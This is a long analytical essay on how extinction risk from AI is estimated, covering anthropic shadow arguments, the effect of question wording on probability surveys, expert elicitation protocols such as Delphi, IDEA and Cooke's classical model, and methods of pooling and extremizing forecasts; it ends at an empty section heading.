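Estimates of extinction risk based on the historical record may suffer from survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that lasted as typical. Observers will never find their own extinction in the record, however dangerous the world is. Similarly, a researcher who finds that none of ten living centenarians has had a fatal heart attack has learned nothing about whether their diet prevents heart attacks.

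Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this bias leads people to underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. Their example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Among 1,000 such planets, eruptions would strike 500 and people would survive on 50 of those, leaving 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of the 550 would have an eruption in their past, so people relying on that record would estimate the chance at 1 in 11, a factor of 5.5 below the true 1 in 2. The error grows with the deadliness of the event, and for events that nobody could survive, the paper concludes that historical estimates deserve "no confidence". It applies the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares.

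Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that avoids the problem. If something sterilised planets often, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Earth formed rather late, so they infer that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the anthropic shadow is real. If people could learn nothing about the risk from having survived, Laplace's formula would have to exclude the 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe, and the ten-year risk would rise from 12.3% to 91%.

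The philosopher Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that the anthropic shadow isn't real. The 1,000-planet calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will find. Geologists have to work in reverse, from what they have found to the chance. Suppose they can't tell whether it is 50% or 10%, and think the two equally likely. Out of 1,000 planets at each level of risk, 500 of the dangerous ones and 900 of the calm ones have no eruption in their past. A clean record should therefore lower the probability they give to the 50% figure to 500/1,400, or 36%. These counts would be the same if eruptions were harmless. Geologists who do find an eruption should favour the 50% figure by five to one, just as they should if everyone always survived.

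Survivors tend to see too few eruptions for any given level of risk. But their survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel. Thomas adds a story about Jill, who lives on Mars, where volcanoes threaten nobody. She studies Earth's record and justifiably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare on Earth. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record and should draw the same conclusion, because the only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is irrelevant to the risk from volcanoes.

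Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes the same point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and survives the first shot. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative should be willing to switch guns for the second round. But players who switch survive both rounds only about one time in 1,000, compared with about half the time for those who keep their gun.

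Crisford finds that the shadow returns under the special assumptions that there are a great many inhabited planets, all with the same risk, and that the geologists should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone living at the same stage of their planet's history. In the example above, 500 of the 550 inhabited planets have clean records if the chance of eruption is 50%, and 900 of 910 do if it is 10%. A clean record is then almost as likely in either case, so belief in the higher figure falls only from 50% to 48%. There is no obvious reason to choose exactly that group of observers, and "the same stage" is hard to define for aliens. In the forum discussion under Rose's post on Thomas's paper (2024), Lukas Finnveden calculates that a more standard choice leaves a small effect in a case with two planets, 38.5% instead of 35.7%. Another commenter, Trammell, attributes even that difference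 to a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias. If humans became capable of science through a single chance step, the bias would loosen their limits on natural extinction risk by less than a factor of two, because the few survivors in a very dangerous world would have reached that step early and would see a short history behind them. The limits fail only if science takes a nearly fixed 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible. Thomas's argument implies that the limits need no correction even in that case. His argument is stronger, and the limits look sound.

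### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from how similar cases turned out, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case itself. Tetlock has defended the outside view even for events that look unique. When Greece nearly left the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

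Base rates work best for natural risks, where there are past cases to count. Stern (2023) reports in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* that one researcher used the frequency of asteroid impacts on the Moon to put the chance of an extinction-level impact on Earth in the next century at 1 in 300 million. Even for this risk, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is 300 times higher, at 1 in a million.

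Data about people are less helpful, even when plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a curve that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population, and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. He advises readers not to take this seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. A count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably suggest a tiny risk, but it would cover only existing systems, and the worry is about future ones.

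Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties as reference classes for AI, and reject them all because none is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds no precedents or close analogies, and instead analyses how much risk a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster growth.

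They are right that no reference class fits well, but this rules out the 0.003% estimate from human history as well as the 12.3% estimate from AI research. Anyone who prefers one class to another has already made an inside-view judgement about which features of AI matter.

Davidson's version of the formula can at least show what a forecast assumes. To get 10% for the next decade after 70 years without extinction, *M* has to be 21, which implies a 1-in-21 chance that AI would have wiped out humanity in its first year of research. That is implausible for 1956, so Hubinger's figure can't be justified by assuming a constant risk. Justifying it requires an argument that AI has become, or will soon become, far more dangerous than it was, and people who make that argument often break the disaster into steps.

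A sceptic who puts the ten-year risk at 0.1% is assuming a first-year chance of about 1 in 10,000. The 70 years that people have survived so far barely lower the estimate, which would be 0.101% without them. It therefore rests almost entirely on the sceptic's initial belief that AI was very unlikely to be lethal.

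## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Comparing the sceptic's starting belief with Hubinger's requires expressing both as numbers. For very small probabilities, the number a person gives depends heavily on the wording of the question.

The most striking evidence comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute put the tournament's extinction questions to 912 college graduates, whose median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction by AI. It then went back to the same group with ten examples of known odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause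 and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. (Some later accounts give the second figure as the answer to the first question.)

The estimated chance of extinction from all causes had fallen by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. At today's population, that reduces the expected deaths from about 410 million to about 550.

The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came with it, so it can't show which mattered. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one reader proposed testing the two separately. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. Tiny answers from the first group would suggest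 that the examples were responsible, while the format would be the more likely cause if the second group gave them.

### Why people might say 5% and mean much less

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an answer to stay close to whatever numbers a person has in mind. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so 5% feels very low. The same probability, expressed as 1 in 20, sounds enormous next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his account, she said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

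Another possibility is rounding. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may round up to 1% to avoid writing 0%. Errors near one end of a scale also tend to go towards the other. A person whose considered view is 0.01% might carelessly answer 2%, but can't err downwards by more than 0.01 percentage points. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect, and cites earlier studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1.

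Anchoring could just as well explain the tiny answers. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was a little below the odds of a newborn becoming president, which people had just read. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant that the risk was very low, without having a particular number in mind.

Examples can also improve a forecast. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can run this kind of test on thousands of people because they know the answers. Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading such an experiment in 2024, and early results suggested that some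 ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events. But lightning is an unusually helpful comparison for bee stings, and nobody knows what comparison would help as much with extinction.

### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers too?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the 2023 announcement, thought that the wording would change the answers of experts and superforecasters less than it changed the public's. Most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Some indirect support comes from Jeffrey Friedman, who studied the tournament forecasters with Mellers. He told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise percentages improved their accuracy most on very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But even those events are far more likely than 1 in 15 million.

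When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on either group. A "less affected" group could still be badly affected. Another commenter imagined the superforecasters' estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. Those factors would reduce their median estimates for extinction by AI, 0.38% and 3%, to around 1 in 300,000 each, removing much of the disagreement between the two groups.

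### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times, and Nolan compared its 2022 survey with Hubinger's post. In the group's *FAQ*, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, argues that a respondent who writes 5% probably doesn't mean 0.0001%, because someone who meant that would round to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those answers were confused attempts at tiny numbers too. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates, even though that thinking should have exposed them to other rare events.

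This works well against the rounding explanation but less well against anchoring. Khan didn't round anything, and she still offered 15% as an optimist's number. The comparison with people who have thought a lot about AI is also hard to interpret, since people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it.

The group's 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), tested some changes of wording directly. Most of the 2,778 respondents answered one of three randomly assigned questions, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

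| What the question asked about | Median answer | Respondents who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second row looks like a mistake in reasoning. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. Researchers favor round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives 10% or more. The share giving 10% or more differs by only four percentage points between the two groups. With samples of 1,321 and 661 people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

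The answers about extinction were therefore fairly stable. However, none of these versions asked for odds or gave examples of rare events, so they did not test the effect that the institute found among the public.

Answers about timing were much less stable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* it didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions also differed in other ways. Only the first included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the second came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Still, 69 years is a very long gap, given that a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

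The forecast even depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Some were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of mastering every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Any estimate of the risk of extinction by 2050 that uses such dates will also depend on how the question was asked.

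### Predicting what other people will say

Even the people who write a question can misinterpret the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its first surveys described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match at that time. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute initially reported as the chance the average expert gave that scenario of happening.

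Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal then worked out that a careful respondent's answer should have depended on how much they trusted the panel.

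Suppose an expert believes there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her forecast of the average share is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

Her best answer is 35% if the scoring rule squares the errors, as LEAP's does. If the rule used the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in three cases out of four. So her belief of 25% could lead her to honestly answer either 35% or 20%.

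Under the same assumptions, an expert who expects a 23% share must believe that the chance *q* of rapid progress is only 5%, the solution to 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.23. The 80% and 20% are invented for illustration, but they show that the original report could have been wrong by a large factor. The figure can't be corrected afterwards, because nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

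By early December 2025, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. In a reply to Bouchard, one of the report's authors defended the question itself, arguing that a vote in 2030 gives the researchers something to score, whereas people might argue forever about whether progress had been "rapid". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already discussed predicting other forecasters' judgements as a way to handle questions whose answers can't be checked. Having something to score is a real advantage, but titotal's remedy of asking people directly for their own probability, and then separately what the panel will say, seems better. The report author who replied to Bouchard also said that LEAP would test how wording affects its results.

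### How many deaths, and what counts as the cause

Some changes of wording change the event being forecast, so the answers should differ. It is a mistake to compare them as if they described the same event. In a study of nuclear risk with the Open Nuclear Network, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths. The XPT used 10% of humanity, which is about 80 times as many. A nuclear war could kill every person in the United States and Russia without meeting the XPT's definition.

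The choice of threshold also affects how much people seem to disagree. XPT experts gave six times the superforecasters' probability of human extinction by 2100, but only about twice their probability of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity. The gap narrowed even more among the 22 people whose two groups gave 25% and 0.1% for 2100. The institute also asked them about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes that included AI causing the population to fall by half or more and human wellbeing to fall sharply. On that question, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the 250-fold disagreement had been about the timing and severity of harm, but the institute changed the period and the outcomes together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

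Disempowerment is harder to define than death. AI Impacts combined it with extinction because either could end humanity's control of its future, but Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. A headline reporting a "5% chance of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

Question writers also need to choose causal words carefully. If a military AI mistook a flock of birds for missiles and generals launched a nuclear war in response, the war would involve AI, but one forecaster might say that AI caused it while another might blame the generals. The phrase "involving AI" will also cover more events over time, because almost any catastrophe will involve AI once hospitals, armies and power grids all run on it.

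### Rewriting "What is your P(doom)?"

"What is your P(doom)?" asks for a probability without clearly describing the event. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that a forecast needs both a probability and a clearly described event before it can be scored.

The first thing to settle is the outcome. Extinction leaves nobody to resolve the question, and people could argue for decades about whether they had been disempowered, so the death of 10% of humanity is a better choice. The question must count only extra deaths. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, or 300 million in five years, which is already more than a third of the threshold. It also needs a test for causation, a deadline and someone to make the decision. One version would be:

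> Will AI cause more than 10% of the world's population to die within a period of five years or less between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036? Only deaths above the number the United Nations projected before 2027 count. AI is the cause if the total would have stayed below 10% had no AI system behaved in a way its operators did not intend or helped people do harm they could not have done without it. The organisers will appoint a panel of five before the question opens, and the panel will decide by majority vote before the end of 2037. If the panel cannot meet, any surviving national academy of sciences may decide.

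Under these rules, the war over the flock of birds counts because the operators did not intend the false alarm. A nuclear war that generals start over a border dispute does not count, even if AI guides the missiles, as long as they could have fought it with older technology. The panel would still have to judge what would have happened without AI, and no wording can entirely remove that difficulty.

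The organisers also have to choose the format in which people answer. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, but that readers may take "1 in 700" for a bigger risk than "1 in 500". It recommends giving numbers in more than one format. A survey could do this by showing anyone who enters 5% that it means 1 in 20, and anyone who enters 1 in a million that it means 0.0001%, and letting them revise. The organisers could also randomly vary the format and the examples to measure how much they affect the answers.

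A person's P(doom) may be quite different from their probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036. Someone might have a P(doom) of 20%, made up of a 4% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036, a 6% chance that it does so later, and a 10% chance that it permanently takes control without killing many people. If they also see a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036 but the survivors recover, their probability of a catastrophe on that scale by then should be 9%, the sum of 4% and 5%.

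## Eliciting and combining expert judgements

When experts answer a question as a group, the most senior or most stubborn of them might decide the answer for everyone. An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities out of people while avoiding such problems. In Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model, experts first answer without knowing what the others think, but the protocols differ in what happens next.

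### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions on which they had no quantitative data, as *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* recounts. Experts fill in a questionnaire and give their reasons. The organiser sends everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organiser combines the final answers, often by taking the mean or median.

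Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate, and the feedback exposes misunderstandings, as when an expert who took "catastrophe" to mean extinction discovers that the others meant something milder. But if the answers converge, the experts may have learned from each other or just drifted towards the majority, and the numbers don't show which. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* warns that the search for consensus can lead a panel to neglect new findings, and that the field has no agreed criteria for a good Delphi study. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed the evidence on elicitation and found too little to say which combination of rounds, feedback and discussion gives the most reliable results.

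### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert looks into the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Thinking about both extremes helps to reduce overconfidence. The group then sees all the answers and discusses what the question means and what evidence people have used. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages them. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, which some forms of group discussion require.

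In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

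These gains are real but small. The intervals improved by about one question out of 13. All eight groups held a discussion, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from talking and how much from looking at the questions again.

IDEA's ranges are also harder to interpret for extinction than for starfish. Monitoring data can show that a range for the number of starfish was too narrow, but if an expert puts the chance of extinction between 1% and 20%, nobody will observe a "true probability" to compare with that range. Hanea and her co-authors would still ask for the range, because it may prompt people to think about how they could be wrong, but they would use only the best estimate afterwards. They call this benefit a sensible intuition that needs more testing.

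### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and the simplest version of IDEA treat all experts equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, to which the organiser knows the answer and the experts don't. One study of food poisoning asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

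For each seed, an expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should land in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. With *N* seeds, actual shares *s* and expected shares *p*, the model calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

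which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck.

Suppose there are ten seeds, and the true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in one expert's four bins. Her *T* is 1.5, and the standard approximation gives a calibration score of about 0.68. A second expert is overconfident, so the truth often falls outside his ranges, and his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. His *T* is 15, and his calibration score is about 0.002. The model weights each expert by multiplying the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It can also set a cut-off below which experts get no weight. Halving the width of his ranges would roughly double the second expert's information score, but it would have to be nearly 400 times the first expert's for the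 two to get equal weight.

The early evidence for these weights was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but notes that the researchers used the same seeds to set the weights and to test them. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi instead set the weights on about 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

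They still measured success by calibration multiplied by information, which the weights are designed to improve. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke's weights won on the combined score because they gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are useful to an engineer who needs a precise estimate, but less obviously so to a planner whose main worry is missing an extreme outcome. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites other studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

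There is stronger evidence that experts differ in skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke's 49 studies failed a standard test of calibration on the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues also randomly reassigned the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. If the differences between experts were just luck, this should have happened in only about two or three panels.

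### Why existential risk has so few seed questions

A seed question is useful only if doing well on it predicts doing well on the question that matters. Hanea and her co-authors therefore recommend seed questions that share that question's subject and format and call for the same kind of thinking. For extinction, these would be past cases in which people gave small probabilities to unprecedented disasters and then learned the outcome. Testing forecasts of 1% or less would take hundreds of such cases.

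Organisers could identify experts who follow AI closely and know the limits of their knowledge by asking smaller questions, such as how a new model will score on a programming test or how many cyberattacks will involve AI next year. The answers wouldn't show who is right about whether a superintelligent system would escape human control. Experts who agree on next year's test scores can give probabilities for that escape that differ by a factor of 200.

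An expert's errors on questions about AI progress also tend to be related. If progress suddenly speeds up, an expert may be too low on ten questions for the same reason, and Cooke's formula will count this as ten separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with related seeds in which a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies on conflict and economics, 18 to 21 seeds contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more seeds of the same kind has limited value because, in Calleo's model, if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set contains no more information than about 15 independent seeds.

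### The 272-expert study

The largest recent elicitation on AI risks used Delphi, which doesn't need seed questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The researchers published the results in June 2026.

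The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk in their area of expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, and once assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective steps. In later rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why. The survey filled in their previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged.

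Without new protections, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five that the experts considered most severe overall.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
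| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

With practical protections, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A computer virus that cost businesses $150 billion and killed nobody would count. Even the threshold of a million deaths is about 800 times lower than the usual one for a global catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have thought mainly about financial losses because they are easier to estimate.

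The study gives no probability of extinction because its top level combines existential threats with every other disaster that crosses any of the thresholds. An expert who gave that level 20 points might have meant a 19% chance of extinction or none. The researchers note that tournament forecasts for disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Combining the 18 probabilities would also be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks can overlap, since one AI-designed virus could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between states. If they overlapped completely, the combined chance would be only that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. The study had no question about the combined chance, and its authors warn against inferring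 that it is high.

### Three ways to pool the same forecasts

The MIT study's figures are means. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel whose members all gave estimates close to 21.5%, or from one in which a fifth were nearly certain of catastrophe and the rest nearly certain there would be none. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes, so the choice of average matters.

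Suppose three experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7.0% and the median is 1%. A third option is to average the odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of the odds multiplies the three together and takes the cube root:

(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0136,

which converts back to a probability of 1.3%. The table shows what happens to each average if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

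| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |

The mean makes sense if the experts have different theories of how AI will develop and a planner considers each theory equally likely to be right. The planner should then give each forecast a weight of one third, for a probability of 7.0%. The drawback is that the highest forecast makes up 95% of the total, so the result depends mostly on whether that expert deserves equal weight. Cooke's model also uses a mean, but weights the experts unequally.

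The median describes a typical panellist's view well, and a few careless or dishonest answers can't move it far. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how high the higher estimates are. The median would still be 1% if the third expert said 99%. Most headline figures from surveys of AI researchers and from the XPT are medians, so they aren't directly comparable with the MIT study's means, even where the questions are similar.

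The geometric mean of odds works well when experts have much the same evidence but make errors of scale, with some ten times too high and others ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether the organiser pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. If a discovery makes everyone cut their odds of extinction by a factor of ten, the geometric mean falls to 0.14% in either order. The ordinary mean gives 0.75% if the organiser pools first and 0.85% if the experts update first, unless the organiser also changes the weights. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny forecasts, and a single expert who answers zero makes the result zero. This is a serious weakness when people's answers can change by a factor of thousands depending on the format of the question.

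Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, also warns that when experts estimate a number, such as how many people a disaster would kill, their errors have fat tails. Adding more experts can make the average of their best guesses worse, because one wild guess can outweigh all the others. He recommends asking each expert for a full probability distribution and pooling those instead. In the *Salmonella* example, the average of 48 experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to the true value of 200. A probability of extinction can't exceed 100%, which limits how far one wild answer can distort the mean, but the distortion can still be large in a panel of three or ten.

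Sometimes it is better not to pool estimates. Hanea and her co-authors note that when experts belong to rival schools of thought, an organiser can show the decision-maker each estimate separately. That seems right when three experts give 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The average is 7%, which none of them believes, and a planner who sees only that figure wouldn't know that the main question is whether the third expert's theory is correct.

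### Extremizing

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm sometimes pushed its pooled forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Forecasters do this because averaging can lose information. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the two odds, (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4, and arrive at 84%. Squaring the odds of the average forecast gives the same answer.

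Extremizing can go badly wrong for rare events because it always pushes forecasts away from 50%. Suppose three people start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their forecast to 1%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, so together they should multiply the odds by about a thousand, which gives a probability of 51%. Extremizing by squaring the odds of the average forecast instead lowers it from 1% to 0.01%, even though all three people found evidence that the risk was higher than the base rate.

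Pushing forecasts away from the base rate would be safer, but forecasters disagree by a factor of thousands about the base rate for extinction by AI. They also can't tell how far to push. Tournament organisers can raise the odds to whichever power would have worked best on hundreds of resolved questions, but most of those questions had probabilities well away from zero. A poor choice of power does limited damage in the middle of the scale, where squaring the odds turns 30% into 16%, but squaring turns the 1.3% from the three experts above into 0.02%. People who study AI risk have also mostly read the same arguments, especially if they have just been through several rounds of Delphi or IDEA, so their forecasts may contain little independent evidence to combine.

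### Who gets onto the panel

Impressive credentials are a poor guide to judgement, though organisers usually look for them. In the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, and none of the most accurate participants had been recommended by their peers. The only clear difference was by gender. Men's 80% intervals contained the truth 61% of the time, and women's 81%. Hanea and her co-authors report similar findings about credentials elsewhere. They advise against weighting experts by anything except their record on similar tasks, and suggest recruiting a varied group, usually of four to ten people.

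This advice leaves open who counts as an expert on extinction. A machine-learning researcher may know how models work but little about how governments respond to emergencies, and a historian of disasters may have the opposite problem. The MIT study accepted people with two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. These rules are reasonable, but they exclude most people who looked briefly at AI risk, dismissed it and moved on to other subjects.

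Some qualified experts won't take part. The MIT researchers invited 826 people from their database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through targeted outreach or volunteered on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 experts, 100 put the chance of a disaster at 20% and 900 put it at 1%, so the group's average is 2.9%. If 60% of the more worried experts answer a survey and only 15% of the others do, the organiser receives 195 replies, a response rate much like MIT's. The average of those replies is 6.8%, but the median is still 1%. Selection can therefore more than double the mean without affecting the median, and the organiser can't correct for it without knowing what the non-respondents believe.

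People who work on a risk full-time tend to give it a high probability, either because studying it has convinced them or because they chose the work after becoming worried. In the second case, their agreement is much weaker evidence, since few people who disagreed would have joined the field. Their reason for joining doesn't make them wrong, but people who study extinction can't check their judgements against thousands of cases, as a doctor who took up cancer research after a death in the family can.

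The MIT study may have strengthened this effect by asking experts to rate only their own specialities. But one result suggests that specialists don't always exaggerate. The full panel ranked overreliance on AI eighth among the risks that most concerned them, while specialists in that risk gave it a severity score that placed it 20th of 24. This is weak evidence, because the two rankings came from different questions.

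Researchers could learn more about whether people study existential risk because they are worried or become worried by studying it. One way is to record what people believe before they enter the field and follow them for several years. If concern usually comes first, newcomers should already be worried when they arrive. Another is to pay randomly chosen people to study the arguments. They should become more worried than a similar group who weren't paid to do so if study causes concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics remained sceptical after many hours on the subject, so study evidently doesn't convince everyone.

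## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters, and their record so far

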